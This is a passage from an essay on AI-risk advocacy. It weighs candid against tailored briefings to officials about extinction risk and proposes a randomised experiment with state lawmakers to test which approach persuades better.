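Candour is also harder for people with less dramatic views. A commenter on Soares's post explained that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't simply say that AI development should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. He compared this demand to that of Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime had to go and then got a government they hadn't wanted. An honest briefing from an advocate with this view would include the 25%, the policies she supports and the ones she fears. It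 will probably make a worse slogan than "everyone dies", but using that slogan would mislead people. Another commenter warned that treating a contested belief as obvious makes listeners less willing to say where they disagree.

Others think the concern about honesty is overdone. One reply to *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argued that officials won't feel deceived if an advocate mentions extinction only later, because people in public life so often say things for tactical reasons. That may be true of party politicians, but it is a poor defence for scientists, whom officials consult for their honest views.

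A campaign can test its messages and stay honest if it uses the results to choose examples, wording and order, but not to choose what it claims to believe. If claiming a 50% risk of extinction gets more signatures than claiming a 10% risk, an advocate who believes 10% should still say 10%. She can also state her main worry first and then turn to the official's. In a meeting about a bill on reporting AI break-ins, she might say, "I'm most afraid of losing control of these systems, and you may not share that fear. But with this bill, you would also learn when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and I'd support it for that reason alone." This takes about fifteen seconds and makes her main reason clear to the official.

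### How to find out which works

Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes but tested them on the public, not on officials. The 2021 emails went to officials, but none mentioned extinction. ControlAI didn't randomise its briefings. None of this work can show whether a candid briefing persuades officials better than a tailored one.

A direct test would randomly assign lawmakers to one of three briefings by the same advocate on the same bill. In the first, the advocate would discuss only misuse. In the second, they would discuss only loss of control. In the third, they would say that loss of control is their main worry, then explain how the bill would help against misuse. If one briefing persuaded 33% of lawmakers to sign and another 48%, researchers would need about 170 lawmakers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three groups would require about 510 meetings,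 roughly three times as many as ControlAI had held in Britain by May 2026. America's state legislatures, where the 2021 experiment took place, have enough members for such a study.

The researchers would need to do more than count signatures. Six months later, they could tell every participant that companies had introduced good filters against misuse, and ask whether they would still support a law on controlling AI systems. If those who had heard only about misuse lost interest, the advocates of candour would be right that a substitute argument wins the wrong kind of support. If they had become more willing to consider other dangers, that would favour starting with the familiar danger. The researchers should also tell the people who had heard only about misuse what the advocate mainly feared, and ask whether they would agree to meet her again.
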